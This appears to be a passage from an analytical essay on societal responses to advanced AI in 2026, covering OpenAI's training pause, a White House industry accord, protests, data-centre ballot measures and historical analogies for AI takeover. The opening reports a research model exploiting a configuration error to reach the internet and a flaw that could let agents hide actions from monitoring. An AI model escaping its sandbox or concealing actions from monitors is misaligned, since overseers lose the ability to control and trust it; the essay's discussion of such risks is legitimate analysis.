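OpenAI's pauses in training were more clearly reactions to accidents. The one in September followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access and letting teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found new flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found others, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions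 from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The pause lasted less than a month. It changed the conditions under which OpenAI trains its models but, as far as outsiders can tell, not what the company is trying to build. The railway managers of 1841 responded similarly to their collision, tightening the rules and then running the trains again.

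On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-page White House accord, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised internal controls against hacking and against biological and chemical threats, a team to check those controls, and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

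These steps could improve accountability if the auditors publish what they find. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

The government's expectations may have had the opposite effect. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and the task force he announced in October is meant to keep America in the lead. Jedlička's definition includes societies that act as though the threshold were near or inevitable, and he accepts that they may speed up as a result. By that definition, the largest response to anticipation so far is probably data centre construction, which companies have financed largely on expectations of what AI will be able to do.

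### Protesters and voters

Street protesters had the clearest demands but the smallest numbers. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people protested outside the technology conference on 17 September. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that more than 300 people marched in London in February and that hundreds marched again later in the year. In November, shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI to demand a treaty against superintelligence, and the organisers announced rallies in about 20 cities. One student, quoted in enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, admitted that the movement might sound like a whisper. Granovetter's model implies that protests this small can grow, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

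The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures to restrict data centres on ballots in ten US states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the industry everywhere except Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. But Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) puts the number of restrictions approved at 44, nearly half of them in Ohio. These included permanent bans, temporary halts, limits on energy use and purely advisory votes.

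Ordinary residents drove much of this. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, and that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development. A campaign group claimed that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If so, the strategy that landowners use in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, spending money to regain the power they lose in votes, failed here.

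But the vote is weak evidence that people fear superintelligence. Residents complained mainly about electricity bills, water, pollution and noise, which are problems they already face. An exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice for Congress, but the question did not separate AI from data centres. In a Wisconsin poll before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. People were using old powers over land and local planning to oppose an unpopular kind of building, which fits the persistence hypothesis as well as a backlash.

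Local bans have had little practical effect so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 earlier bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that the industry expects to bring online by 2027. The 2.3 gigawatts leaves out projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. The low figure also shows that companies can easily build in the next county instead.

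A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governor's race, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, and Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030. If she persuades the legislature to agree, companies may have to change their plans for several years. Even then, they might move the computing to other states or abroad, which would change where AI runs but have little effect on its development.

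By early December 2026, people had delayed some training and some construction, tightened security and obtained promises of audits. None of this clearly meets Jedlička's standard for a social singularity, though the promised audits are not yet due and most of the ballot measures are only a month old.

### Conquest is a different kind of break

Writers who fear a hostile superintelligence often cite past invasions to show how fast a more capable newcomer can overthrow a large society. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire with a few hundred Spaniards, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than two hundred. These writers compare humanity to the Aztecs and AI to the Spaniards.

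Cases like the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs are evidence about whether AI could seize power. They are much weaker evidence about how people respond to automation, because Aztec rulers had not delegated their decisions to the Spaniards and then become dissatisfied with the results. Combining the two kinds of evidence makes the abrupt-change hypothesis look better supported than it is.

Invasion and internal upheaval sometimes overlap. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed many defenders. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. In 1644 a Chinese general opened a pass in the Great Wall to Manchu forces because he needed their help against rebels, and the Manchus stayed to rule for more than 250 years. These cases suggest that a divided society is easier for outsiders to conquer. A bitter conflict between supporters and opponents of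 AI could therefore make people less able to control AI. Jedlička mentions this risk of mobilisation only indirectly.

The British East India Company began as a trading firm, acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and came to govern much of India over about a century. Its history fits neither group, since it resembles a gradual loss of control more than a sudden break.

### Could a revolt still succeed?

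Jedlička and Kulveit's group disagree most directly about force. Granovetter's model suggests how automated policing might work. In the first crowd of 100, the police can prevent the riot by arresting only the person whose threshold is 1, if they can find that person in time. No police force can measure thresholds today, but software that reads everyone's messages might estimate them fairly well. Jedlička himself raises the possibility that a superintelligent system could predict uprisings or provoke them.

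Surveillance has not always been enough to keep a government in power. East Germany's government knew a great deal about its opponents through a secret police with about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers, in a country of about 16 million people. It fell because its armed forces hesitated to use violence. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of armed police and soldiers. The local commanders had no clear orders from Berlin and were unwilling to start a massacre, so they let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

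Kulveit and colleagues' assumption is therefore most plausible for a state that has automated its police and army, and no state has done this yet. This gives opponents of AI a reason to act early, while soldiers can still refuse to fire, but most people have not yet felt the danger.

A failed revolt can leave people worse off than no revolt, as Jedlička concedes. Printing helped to break the Church's authority in much of Germany, but printed pamphlets also helped to start a revolt in 1524 and 1525, when German peasants rose against their lords in the name of the new religious ideas. The princes' armies killed perhaps 100,000 of them. Luther sided with the princes, who ended up with more power over their subjects and the churches.

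Even a successful revolt may favour the people already in charge. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The staff's rapid mobilisation weakened the board, which had the formal power to restrain him.

### What would count against Jedlička?

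Jedlička's theory allows almost any outcome. A backlash might stop AI, or it might fail, or governments might crush it and entrench themselves for decades. He says that nobody can predict when a social singularity will happen or what it will be like, and that he has not worked out what conditions make each mechanism decisive.

Threshold models offer a reasonable defence for predicting a revolt without giving a date. If one person's mood can determine whether an incident ends in a broken window or a riot, no theory could justifiably give a date. But the same reasoning also protects the theory that no revolt will ever come, because a year without a revolt is compatible with both.

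A narrower claim would be easier to test. For example, he could predict that before AI does half of today's office work, at least one of the countries leading its development will legally stop or cap the training of the most advanced models, mainly because of what people expect those models to do. If AI took over most office work in both America and China without any such law, the prediction would be wrong. A ban that followed a deadly accident would not confirm it, since people would be reacting to something that had already happened.
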